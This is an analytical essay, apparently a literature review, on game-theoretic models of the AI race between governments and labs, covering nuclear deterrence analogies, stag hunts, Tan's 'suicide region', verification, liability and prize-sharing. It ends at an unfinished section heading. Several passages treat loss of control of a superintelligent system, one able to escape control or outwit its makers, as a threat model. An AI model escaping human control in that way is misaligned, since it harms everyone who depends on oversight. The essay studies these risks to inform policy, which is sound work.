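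How much the leader should concede to end this threat depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose the reckless programme would add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the leader thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the prize is good, it should be willing to concede almost twice the value of the prize to remove that added risk. If it thinks a catastrophe would be only four times as bad, it should concede no more than 8% of the prize's value. The threat therefore works best against a leader that already fears a catastrophe. The country making the threat must also be close enough to the frontier to build something dangerous, so its leverage grows as the capability gap narrows.

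The assurance is again the weak part, because once the trailing country has the chips, it can use them to develop AI faster, and the leader may not be able to tell whether it has stopped. The leader might also respond with its own threat. Kahn foresaw this problem in his "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", which would destroy the world if the Soviet Union broke any rule on an American list. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine with their own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

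A trailing country also has other options. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks China has rational grounds to feel insecure about America's lead. He suggests China might respond by seeking control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips.

### What else differs, and which way it pushes

Nuclear retaliation is a deliberate act by an enemy, while a loss of control over AI would be an accident, and people tend to think that skill prevents accidents. The Soviet Union could not stop American missiles by engineering its own carefully, but a laboratory that considers its rivals careless may sincerely believe that it can build the same system safely. Kahn noticed that policymakers were particularly repelled by the idea of being killed by their own equipment and preferred to be killed by the other side. That repulsion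 could strengthen restraint, but only among leaders who accept that their own AI could kill them. Other leaders find it easier to continue developing AI because the danger is an accident rather than an attack.

The lack of anything comparable to Hiroshima also weakens restraint. The Modern War Institute essay points out that the effects of the first atomic bombs were immediate and visible to everyone, whereas people may recognise a superintelligence only gradually. Governments could also frighten their rivals by testing bombs in deserts, without destroying a city. A loss of control over AI bad enough to convince every doubter might already be the catastrophe. A smaller accident could serve as a warning, but demonstrations can also lead rivals to speed up, as Stalin did with the Soviet bomb project after Hiroshima.

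Fear of nuclear war did little to stop the superpowers from building weapons. But an AI system could do harm while its developers are still training it, or while only their staff use it. If leaders believe this, their fear strengthens restraint in development as well as in use. Rules that apply only at release would come too late to prevent such harm. According to Ferguson, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks some companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. By then a model may have been running inside the company for months.

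If an AI can be dangerous during training, leaders also lose the moment at which they are used to exercising restraint. A nuclear launch requires an order from a president, who can refuse to give it. A training run continues without such an order, and the engineers running it may regard continuing as routine.

Restraint is harder when it means giving up large civilian benefits. Civilians could get electricity and medical treatments from nuclear technology without anyone building a warhead, but the same AI system might both design medicines and help someone make a weapon. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks the United States and China could share an interest in containing the most dangerous uses, but expects the benefits of wide scientific access to make this extremely hard. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian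 AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could check a promise about one only by looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Countries would give up less by pausing AI development than by abandoning the technology, since people could keep using existing systems.

Governments controlled the nuclear arsenals, so a frightened president could decline to launch. In AI, private companies do much of the leading work. Ferguson counts around five companies in the race, perhaps only two, and compares them to Mafia families that no regulator could restrain. He puts the budget of the American government's centre for AI standards at $10 million, less than the pay of one senior researcher at a top laboratory. Governments also cannot recall every copy of a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

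A company also has less to lose than the society around it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion hopes to gain another $1 trillion but might cause $9 trillion of damage. If it had to pay for all the damage, the gamble would be worth taking only if the chance of disaster were below 10%. Bankruptcy limits its loss to $1 trillion, which raises that threshold to 50%. This limit doesn't matter if the disaster kills the owners too, but for lesser disasters private development weakens restraint. However, a government can order its own companies to stop, which it cannot do with a foreign rival.

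Finally, there is no agreed line between safe and unsafe AI systems. Everyone can tell whether a country has used a nuclear weapon, so a promise never to use one first is easy to understand. AI systems improve in steps, and each step may look harmless. If every new system carried a 1% risk, most leaders might accept the next one, yet the combined risk over twenty systems would be about 18%. A cautious developer that doesn't know where the danger begins might stop early. But rivals who want to stop together need a stopping point that both can recognise, so on balance the lack of an agreed line weakens restraint.

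### A difference of degree

Sceptics can reply that nuclear danger was never as orderly as this comparison suggests. Schelling relied on the risk of a war that neither side had chosen, and Kahn worried about coding errors. The Modern War Institute essay notes that people feared that a doomsday device might be triggered by accident, and that in 1949 some senior Americans refused to believe the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, even after aircraft had collected radioactive samples. Self-deterrence was part of the Cold War too. Michaels notes that some in the West worried that NATO would be unwilling to use nuclear weapons on West German soil. On this view, an AI catastrophe differs from nuclear war only in degree, because it involves more accident and more ignorance.

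This reply is persuasive about accidents, but locks and chains of command protect nuclear weapons by controlling people, whereas AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Two governments can avoid deliberate nuclear attacks on each other by keeping a promise not to fire, but they could keep a promise to build superintelligence carefully and still lose control of it.

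The reply is less persuasive about the assurance. By deciding against an air strike on Cuba, Kennedy avoided the act most likely to bring immediate retaliation, although an accident could still have started a war. A government that stops its AI project alone may remove about half the danger, as in the example with two independent projects, or none of it. It would gain much more from stopping if its rival stopped too.

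## When a shared danger makes a mutual halt stable

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple game to model whether either of two rival governments would want to restart its AI project after both had stopped. The answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad the governments think it would be.

### A race between equals

The game has two equally capable players, such as the United States and China, and each chooses to race or to pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If at least one races, one of them builds superintelligence, and with probability q the builder loses control of it. Both players then get D, the payoff from catastrophe. If the builder keeps control, it gets W and its rival gets L. If both race, each is equally likely to come first. L and D are negative payoffs.

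Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. One player's payoffs are then:

| Outcome | Formula | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | (1 − q)W + qD | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both race | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses alone | (1 − q)L + qD | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a risk of 5%, each player does better by racing. Racing yields 0.5 rather than 0 if the rival pauses, and −0.45 rather than −1.4 if the rival races. Both players therefore race and get −0.45 each, though both would prefer the 0 from both pausing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, racing against a rival that has paused yields −1.0, so each player prefers to pause if the other does, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

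The change comes at 10%, where racing alone is worth exactly 0. This is the break-even risk of a single decision-maker.

L does not affect this point, because no one can lose the race if everyone has halted. This partly answers an objection from Leopold Aschenbrenner, which the post quotes. He thinks a treaty between two governments that understood superintelligence would be extremely unstable, since each would be tempted to break out and would fear that the other might. In the stag hunt, neither government is tempted to break out while the other keeps to the treaty, but each still fears that the other might.

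The post also answers Hunter Ash, who calls himself about as far from "an AI safetyist" as possible. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same action. A country that stopped would have nothing to retaliate with, so he thinks deterrence fails unless the risk of catastrophe is well over 50%. In this game, a 50% threshold is right only if one thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. But Ash is right that a country that stops alone is badly exposed, since it gets the worst payoff in the table at either level of risk.

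### How much trust a halt requires

Even when a mutual halt is stable, pausing can be a worse choice than racing for a government that doubts its rival will pause. At a 20% risk, a government loses 1.0 by racing if its rival has paused, and 0.8 by pausing if its rival is racing. Let t be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is the better choice when 1.0 × t is greater than 0.8 × (1 − t), so t must be above 44%. At a 12% risk, the government loses only 0.2 by racing against a paused rival but 0.88 by pausing against a racing one, so t must be above 81%.

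The same calculation gives the trust that a government needs at other levels of risk, and shows what happens if it thinks defeat would be as bad as catastrophe:

| Risk of catastrophe | Trust needed if losing is worth −1 | Trust needed if losing is worth −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

According to the post, an agreement becomes feasible once the risk of catastrophe passes 10%. That is strictly correct, but at 11% each side would have to be 90% sure that the other would halt. The fear of losing can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but at a 20% risk it can raise the trust a government needs from 44% to 80%.

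If one side races, the other's best response is to race too, unless catastrophe is certain, because in this game stopping alone removes none of the danger. Fear therefore makes a mutual halt possible but does not bring it about. Two governments that both considered the race disastrous could keep racing for years, each correctly expecting the other to continue.

An observer also can't tell which game two countries are in just by watching them race, since racing by both is a stable outcome in either game. Grace (2026) makes a related point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on the AI Impacts blog, that developers go fast and say they are racing, but going fast may not be good for them, even from a selfish standpoint.

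In some other models, fear has a stronger effect. Roussel and colleagues describe a world of "Trust", in which each state would pause only if its rival did. They find that at a higher level of fear, a state would pause even if its rival kept racing. If both states are this afraid, they stop without needing to trust each other, an outcome the paper calls "Safe Harmony".

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's development is ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or hold back, and when the risk is high, holding back is the only equilibrium. In this model, a leader that stops reduces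 the danger, at least until its rival catches up. Whether fear can end a race without trust therefore depends largely on how much one side can reduce the danger by stopping alone.

### Two models from RAND

Many governments would find it easier to slow down than to stop. Abraham and colleagues study two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They assume that one country or the other will develop AGI. The country that comes first gets A. The other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

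Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds the perceived cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller than c, mutual caution becomes stable, but so does mutual acceleration. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 30%, the gain is 1.6. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1, while mutual caution is stable if c is 3. To choose caution, each country needs a level of trust in the other equal to the gain divided by c, which is 53% when c is 3.

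This comparison depends on the gain from accelerating as well as on fear. If accelerating raised a country's chance of coming first from 50% to just 55%, the gain would be 0.4, and a perceived cost of 1 would be enough to make a mutual halt stable. Two governments could therefore escape the prisoner's dilemma without becoming more afraid, if they learned that accelerating helps less than they had thought.

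In a second version the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Each can now stay cautious for as long as the other does, and accelerate permanently if the other cheats. Suppose ordinary AI products earn the same at either pace. Mutual caution is then stable if

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B),

where p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With a 10% chance of arrival per round, the countries in the example need a perceived cost of only 0.16, a tenth of what they needed when they chose once. A country that cheats gains an edge only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it starts a race that exposes both to the full cost.

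Profits earned before AGI arrives can make mutual caution unstable. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that must keep to one pace until AGI arrives. If the perceived cost is 2, caution would be stable in the one-off game. But with a 10% chance of AGI per round, caution is no longer stable if a country that accelerates alone earns more than about 0.04 extra per round from ordinary AI. Even governments that fear a catastrophe may therefore speed up for modest commercial gains when AGI seems distant.

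Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do the arrival of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes. A threat to resume the race is useful only while the country making it can still compete, and a decisive weapon might end its ability to do so.

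The model suggests conditions for cooperation only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals and the spread of the technology. If each year of racing carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, the cumulative risk would pass 10% in the sixth year, enough to turn the LessWrong game into a stag hunt.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* tries to show, without estimating the risk, that the race is a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should be afraid to race.

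Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap and overcame the other side's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Developers would also be most likely to lose control during a sudden leap, and a system able to defeat any army would threaten the country that built it. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it believed the other would not.

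The argument is strongest against officials who want a Manhattan Project because they believe the winner would dominate the world. An official who expects AGI to bring gradual gains in wealth and military power can reject that assumption and keep racing. That official has less to fear from losing, but also less reason to think that a rival will attack or that winning will end in ruin.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of their game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better bet if the rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. These payoffs are only illustrative, but they also claim that, in general, the trust a state needs falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a mutual race.

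A larger difference between the payoffs of a mutual halt and a mutual race lowers the trust needed for a halt if it grows only because restraint becomes more attractive. It may not if the difference grows because defeat becomes worse. In the LessWrong game at a 20% risk, changing the payoff for losing from −1 to −9 increases the difference from 1.8 to 5.0, yet the trust needed rises from 44% to 80%. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states find defeat intolerable, so a halt between them would need better verification than the paper suggests.

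### What verification has to establish

In a stag hunt, inspectors only have to make each side confident enough that the other is complying. An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how a state can prefer not to risk extinction and still build. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that its superintelligence would escape control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds. If inspections lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10%, it would hold back.

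Inspections don't have to be perfect to have such an effect, and they can miss more secret projects when the two governments fear a catastrophe more. Suppose a government initially thinks there is an even chance that its rival is secretly racing, and that inspectors would find a secret project 60% of the time. If the inspectors never raise false alarms and find nothing, the government should become 71% confident that its rival has stopped. In the LessWrong game, that is enough to keep a halt stable when the risk of catastrophe is 20%, but not when it is 12%. At the lower risk, the government would need to be 81% confident, so inspectors would have to find just over 77% of secret projects.

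The inspectors must also be quick. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated model, a round lasts as long as a country takes to notice cheating and respond. If slow inspections raised the chance of AGI arriving within a round from 10% to 50%, the cost needed to keep both countries cautious would rise from 0.16 to 0.8. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect when firms can hide new systems until they deploy them. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it harder for both to hold back.

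Katzke and Futerman think a secret superintelligence project would be hard to conceal because it would need enormous data centres visible to satellites. They would supplement satellite monitoring with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. They acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. Satellite images also can't show what the computers inside a building are doing. The delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model concerns capable systems that a company has built but not released, and another government could find these only by looking inside the company.

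Inspections could expose military and economic secrets, a problem Vaynman and Volpe raise. Katzke and Futerman think states could keep the largest training centres separate from military computers, and would tolerate some exposure to avoid such a dangerous race. This is plausible, but only for a treaty limited to the largest projects.

Governments could also reduce how much they need to trust each other. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience might help even where inspections are poor, because a country that expects to survive its rival's success has less to lose by stopping first.

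### A frozen world, a shared estimate and a single will

A mutual halt may still carry risk, because AI systems that already exist may be dangerous. The LessWrong game leaves this risk out and assumes that a halt keeps the world as it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, existing systems keep creating risk during a pause until safety catches up. Suppose AI is one year of full-speed development ahead of safety, and safety advances at half that speed. The pause must then last two years, and at a risk of 2% a year it carries a total risk of about 4%. In the LessWrong game, a 4% risk would make the halt worth −0.36 instead of 0. Racing alone would then look better than halting until its own risk reached 13.6%, instead of 10%. A third country that kept building would weaken the halt in the same way.

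A halt could also be better than the status quo. If the time gained for safety research were worth 0.5, racing alone would stop being attractive at a risk of 5%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on this kind of improvement when they raise the value of neither side racing from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of deterrence and cooperation, and conclude that the race is then a stag hunt. The case for a mutual halt may therefore depend as much on how the two sides use it as on how much they fear a catastrophe.

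Both players in the game are assumed to have the same estimate of q, and in the RAND model of 2025 they are also assumed to judge the risks and benefits alike. But if American officials put the risk at 20% and Chinese officials put it at 5%, China prefers to race whatever the United States does. American officials who know this should race too, despite their greater fear. A frightening report that persuades only one side therefore doesn't make a halt stable. Each government also has to know that the other takes the danger seriously.

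Finally, the game treats each government as one person with one set of preferences. Katzke and Futerman consider it a danger to the United States that a few people could use superintelligence to seize power, but those people might see it as a benefit. A reader commenting on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* adds that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The author replies that heads of AI companies may well think this way, though most government officials probably don't.

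A government must also ensure that its companies and successors honor the agreement. If each new administration were 90% likely to continue a halt, the halt would have about a 73% chance of surviving three changes of administration. At a 12% risk of catastrophe, a rival that looked that far ahead would have reason to keep racing, even if it completely trusted the president who signed the agreement.

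## Why a shared danger may not slow a race

A government that trusts its rival to stop may have good reason to stop as well. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first posted in December 2025, revised in May 2026) that if each side instead expects the other to go ahead, the prospect of a worse catastrophe does nothing to slow them down. Either may deploy a system even if it expects the system to do it more harm than good. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

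### A loss that drops out

In Tan's model, two countries compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader, which pays an investment cost I, and the other is the follower. With probability π the system is safe and the two countries divide a prize V. The follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe and each country suffers damage D. Their expected payoffs are:

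Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country prefers to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Under the cancellation effect, a follower that has deployed nothing dangerous still suffers the full damage from its rival's deployment, so holding back has not protected it. The preemption threshold is the size of prize above which a country deploys to get ahead of its rival.

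Tan compares this with a survival threshold, above which deploying is better than a world in which nobody deploys. That world is worth zero, so the damage now counts, and deployment is worth its expected cost only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Suppose the follower gets no share, the investment is 1 and the chance of safety is 50%. The preemption threshold is then 2, whatever the damage. The survival threshold is 12 if the damage is 10, and 102 if the damage is 100. With a prize of 8 and damage of 10, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower expects to lose 5. Both countries would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lose 2 as the leader than 5 as the follower. The Lowy Institute essay remarks that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but either country in this example would deploy at those odds.

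Damage does affect the decision in the nuclear first strike that Tan uses for contrast. If the strike has a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize needed to justify it equals the survival threshold in this example, so it rises from 12 to 102 as the damage rises from 10 to 100. A nuclear attacker stays safe by waiting, unlike a country in the AI race.

Two of Tan's propositions contain algebra slips, but the main conclusion still holds once they are corrected. Proposition 2 includes the prize V in its condition for the suicide region to exist, although neither threshold depends on V. The correct condition is D > SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). If the follower gets nothing, any damage above zero is enough. In the example, if the follower gets a tenth of the prize, the damage must exceed 0.25. Proposition 3 subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order. The first threshold is fixed and the second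 rises with the damage, so the second minus the first grows, from 10 to 100 in the example.

He goes too far in his abstract, however, when he says that "higher catastrophic risk" does not deter the race. That is true of the size of the damage but not of its probability. If the chance of safety fell from 50% to 10%, the preemption threshold would rise from 2 to 10. The countries would wait because the prize had become less likely, even if they were indifferent to the damage.

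In the model, a race can also end early. Tan assumes that the chance of safety rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose ten years of research would raise that chance to 50%, and the prize stays at 8. A country prefers to lead as soon as the chance of safety passes one in eight, which happens after just under two years. One country then deploys a system with a seven-in-eight chance of ruining both, though both would be better off if they both waited.

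Tan's payoffs leave out the loss of sovereignty that the Lowy essay emphasises, since a follower with no share gets zero if the leader's system is safe. If the follower's payoff from such a defeat were −1 instead, the preemption threshold in the example would fall from 2 to 1. The decision to preempt depends on fear of defeat, not on fear of a shared catastrophe.

### The saviour premium

The damage cancels only if both countries are equally likely to cause it. Suppose a country thinks that its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. It now faces a 40% chance of ruin if it leads and a 50% chance if it follows, so leading seems the safer course. Tan calls the extra incentive to lead the "saviour premium". It equals the damage multiplied by the difference in safety. For a follower with no share, the preemption threshold becomes

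(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

This country races harder when it fears a catastrophe more. With an investment of 1, the threshold is 1.67 if the damage is negligible, 0.83 if the damage is 5, and zero if the damage is 10. Above 10, the threshold is negative, and the country would deploy even if the prize were worthless, just to keep its rival from deploying first.

The effect reverses when a country thinks its rival's system is safer. If it gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 60%, its threshold rises from 4 to 22 as the damage rises from 10 to 100. If both sides agreed on whose system was safer, greater fear would hold back the side with the more dangerous one. But if each thinks its own is safer, they can't both be right, yet both will hurry.

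Tan sees this belief in the leaders of several AI companies. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to its competitors. A company that wanted only profits might say the same things, so these statements are weak evidence that the saviour premium drives these leaders. But the model shows that a leader could sincerely fear AI and still race, so a leader's fear is a poor predictor of restraint.

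### Whether stopping would stop the rival

Tan's result is consistent with *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, in which enough fear makes a mutual halt stable. The cancellation effect also occurs in that game, but only when the rival is racing. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing against a racing rival is better than pausing by 0.8, however bad the catastrophe would be. Against a rival that has paused, the damage counts in full. If the payoff from catastrophe fell from −9 to −99, the loss from racing alone would grow from 1 to 19. A government would then prefer to pause if it were more than 4% confident that its rival would pause, down from 44%.

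The same adjustment can be made to Tan's model. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if a country holds back, and suppose the follower gets no share. Holding back then has an expected cost of r(1 − π)D, and the country deploys only if

V > (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π.

With an investment of 1 and a 50% chance of safety, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Damage of 10 | Damage of 100 |
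|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 0% | 12 | 102 |

The first row is Tan's AI race, and the last is his nuclear standoff. The damage cancels only if the rival is certain to deploy. When the damage is 100, even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12. Tan and those who see a stag hunt therefore disagree about whether anything can prevent the rival from deploying, even if they agree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

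A rival's own fear of disaster might lead it to stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. After one firm stops, the other continues only while the percentage increase in its profits from further progress is greater than the added risk of disaster. For example, it would continue if another month of work raised profits by 3% and carried a 2% risk of disaster, but it would stop if the risk were 4%.

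In every equilibrium of the game with perfect observation, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too, so it prevents the outcome that Tan treats as inevitable.

This depends on the rival noticing quickly and responding rationally. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational, every equilibrium has this outcome. At intermediate levels of confidence, faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, an immediate stop is stable again.

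Holding back can also help when the rival goes ahead. Both Tan and the LessWrong post assume that only the first system matters. The post's author argues that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or stop it from being completed. But the author adds in a comment that if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, each side might prefer to pause no matter what the other did.

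The payoffs in the post's game support this if each country that races adds an independent risk of catastrophe. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. At a risk of 20% per country, a mutual race is worth −3.24 to each country, while pausing against a racing rival is worth −2.6. Pausing becomes the better reply to a racing rival once the risk per country exceeds about 11%. Fear would then be enough to end the race, even without trust. This version is more realistic if systems can do serious harm during training, before anyone has won.

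### The boldest competitor

In Tan's basic model the two countries are equally exposed to the danger, but real competitors may fear it to very different degrees. In the Vanderbilt University working paper *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studies several developers that each choose how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the competition, but loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe that ruins everyone.

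The risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions, so any stricter developer can loosen its restrictions to match and become more competitive without adding danger. In equilibrium, all the developers therefore choose the same level of restriction, however unequal their fears. The prospect of catastrophe no longer affects the stricter developers' decisions about how far to loosen, just as it drops out of the decisions of Tan's countries.

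The danger of catastrophe still matters to a developer thinking of going beyond the others, because doing so would increase the risk. Whether the others' level is stable depends on the developer that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe. If that developer has no reason to go further, no other developer does either.

In Polborn's numerical example, two developers each consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good, and the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. If a developer whose technology is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time, even the safest equilibrium carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. The chance rises to 42% if the same advantage wins 95% of the time. A lone developer would accept no risk, since it has no rival to beat.

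Fear reduces the danger in this model only if both developers feel it. If both came to think a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as victory is good, the risk would fall from 6.7% to 0.7%, but if only one did, the risk would not change. Total recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a developer whose rival has abandoned all restrictions gains nothing by keeping its own.

Polborn introduces the problem with an episode from the Second World War, when some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. According to a later history, he decided to go ahead only if the calculated risk was no more than about three in a million, and the result was slightly lower. By the break-even formula, that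 limit would be right for someone who thinks the loss is about 330,000 times as large as the prize.

Under Tan's model, Compton would have had no reason to set a limit if he had been sure that Germany would build the bomb anyway and that it might ignite the atmosphere whoever built it. He did set one, which suggests that he thought American restraint could still prevent the disaster, or that he did not reason this way. The episode is a weak test of what a frightened leader would do, because the estimated risk fell below the limit and the project never had to stop. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" to think that anyone could have calculated such a risk so exactly.

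He also finds that two competitors are the most dangerous number, at least if nobody values victory more than survival. With five developers in the example, the risk falls from 42% to 32%, because being slightly more reckless is less likely to beat four rivals than one. In a later model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that more competitors make AGI more dangerous. They assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources and that each firm divides its portion between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends on how they compete.

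The 2026 model has its own version of the suicide region. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI would have a negative expected value for them.

### Liability and shared prizes

If the damage cancels because leader and follower suffer it equally, one remedy is to make the leader suffer more. Tan proposes a private liability that falls only on the country or company that deploys an unsafe system. In the example with damage of 10, a liability of 10 would raise the preemption threshold from 2 to 12, the original survival threshold. A liability of 20 would raise it to 22, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together. Tan calls this the double liability rule because the leader's penalty equals the combined damage to both players.

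Nobody can collect the money after a catastrophe that kills everyone, so Tan proposes collecting it beforehand. A developer would place money in escrow or in a catastrophe bond and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed.

This does not quite match his equations, in which the developer pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe. If the developer were certain to pay, a deposit of 10 would have the same effect as one of 20 in the example. But a developer could avoid paying by obtaining a certificate, so the scheme would depend on whether inspectors can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

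Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability is better suited to disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of a power grid, and that even a partial deposit would help. Liability is also easier to impose on companies than on countries, since no authority can require a deposit from both the United States and China.

His second remedy is to share the prize. In a "windfall clause", developers promise in advance to distribute part of any extraordinary gains from AGI. If leader and follower each got half, coming first would bring no advantage, so no prize would be large enough to justify preemption. But small concessions achieve little. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the threshold in the example only from 2 to 4. Closing the suicide region would require giving the follower about 45% of the prize if the damage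 were 10, and 49.5% if it were 100.

A winner might also break its promise. Tan assumes that the winner can dominate its rival in every domain, and such a winner would have little need to honour an agreement. The promise is more credible if the victory is less complete. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country that comes second still benefits from the technology, and Fearon expects a nuclear-armed loser to keep its independence. If they are right, the loser already has a share, and the suicide region is smaller than in Tan's example.

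Tan wants to combine prize-sharing with verification. If inspectors could show that a rival was far from being able to deploy, a country could stop worrying that the rival would deploy first, and wait until the benefits of deployment justified the expected harm. Near the end of a race, though, inspectors might reveal that one side was about to win, which would give the other a reason to rush out an unfinished system. A guaranteed share of the prize would weaken that reason.

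*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a period in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The labs race too fast because each wants to win the commercial prize and each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. The model offers a way to compare prize-sharing, which addresses the first cause, with liability, which addresses the second.

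Removing the contest for the prize would close more than 90% of the gap between those two probabilities. Gan's figures imply that making each lab count the danger to all three, while leaving the contest alone, would close more than 60%. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, removing the contest would close 69% of the gap, and making labs count the whole danger would close about 81%. Either remedy could therefore close most of the gap if someone could implement it fully.

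These percentages are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. Unlike Tan's countries, each of Gan's labs is a separate source of danger, so a lab that slows down alone makes everyone a little safer. But its rivals only partly match its slowdown, and the total risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

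Labs might also accept restraint in exchange for something they want. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange for labs to share computing power and data. Labs that bypassed it would lose access to future deals, and the paper claims that this would eventually close the suicide region. But sharing resources also speeds up progress, so the intermediary would charge a fee to cover the added risk of catastrophe. The money might pay for safety work or compensate people after a limited accident, but it would be useless if a catastrophe killed everyone. The scheme would also have to begin before AI was advancing too quickly, and at that stage labs might see less need for it.

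## How a lead or a close race changes the risk rivals accept

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between AI teams of unequal ability, and several later models build on it. In the model, a team far ahead can be safe without losing the race, while a team only just ahead takes less care over safety, even if both expect the same disaster.

### A leader with a rival close behind

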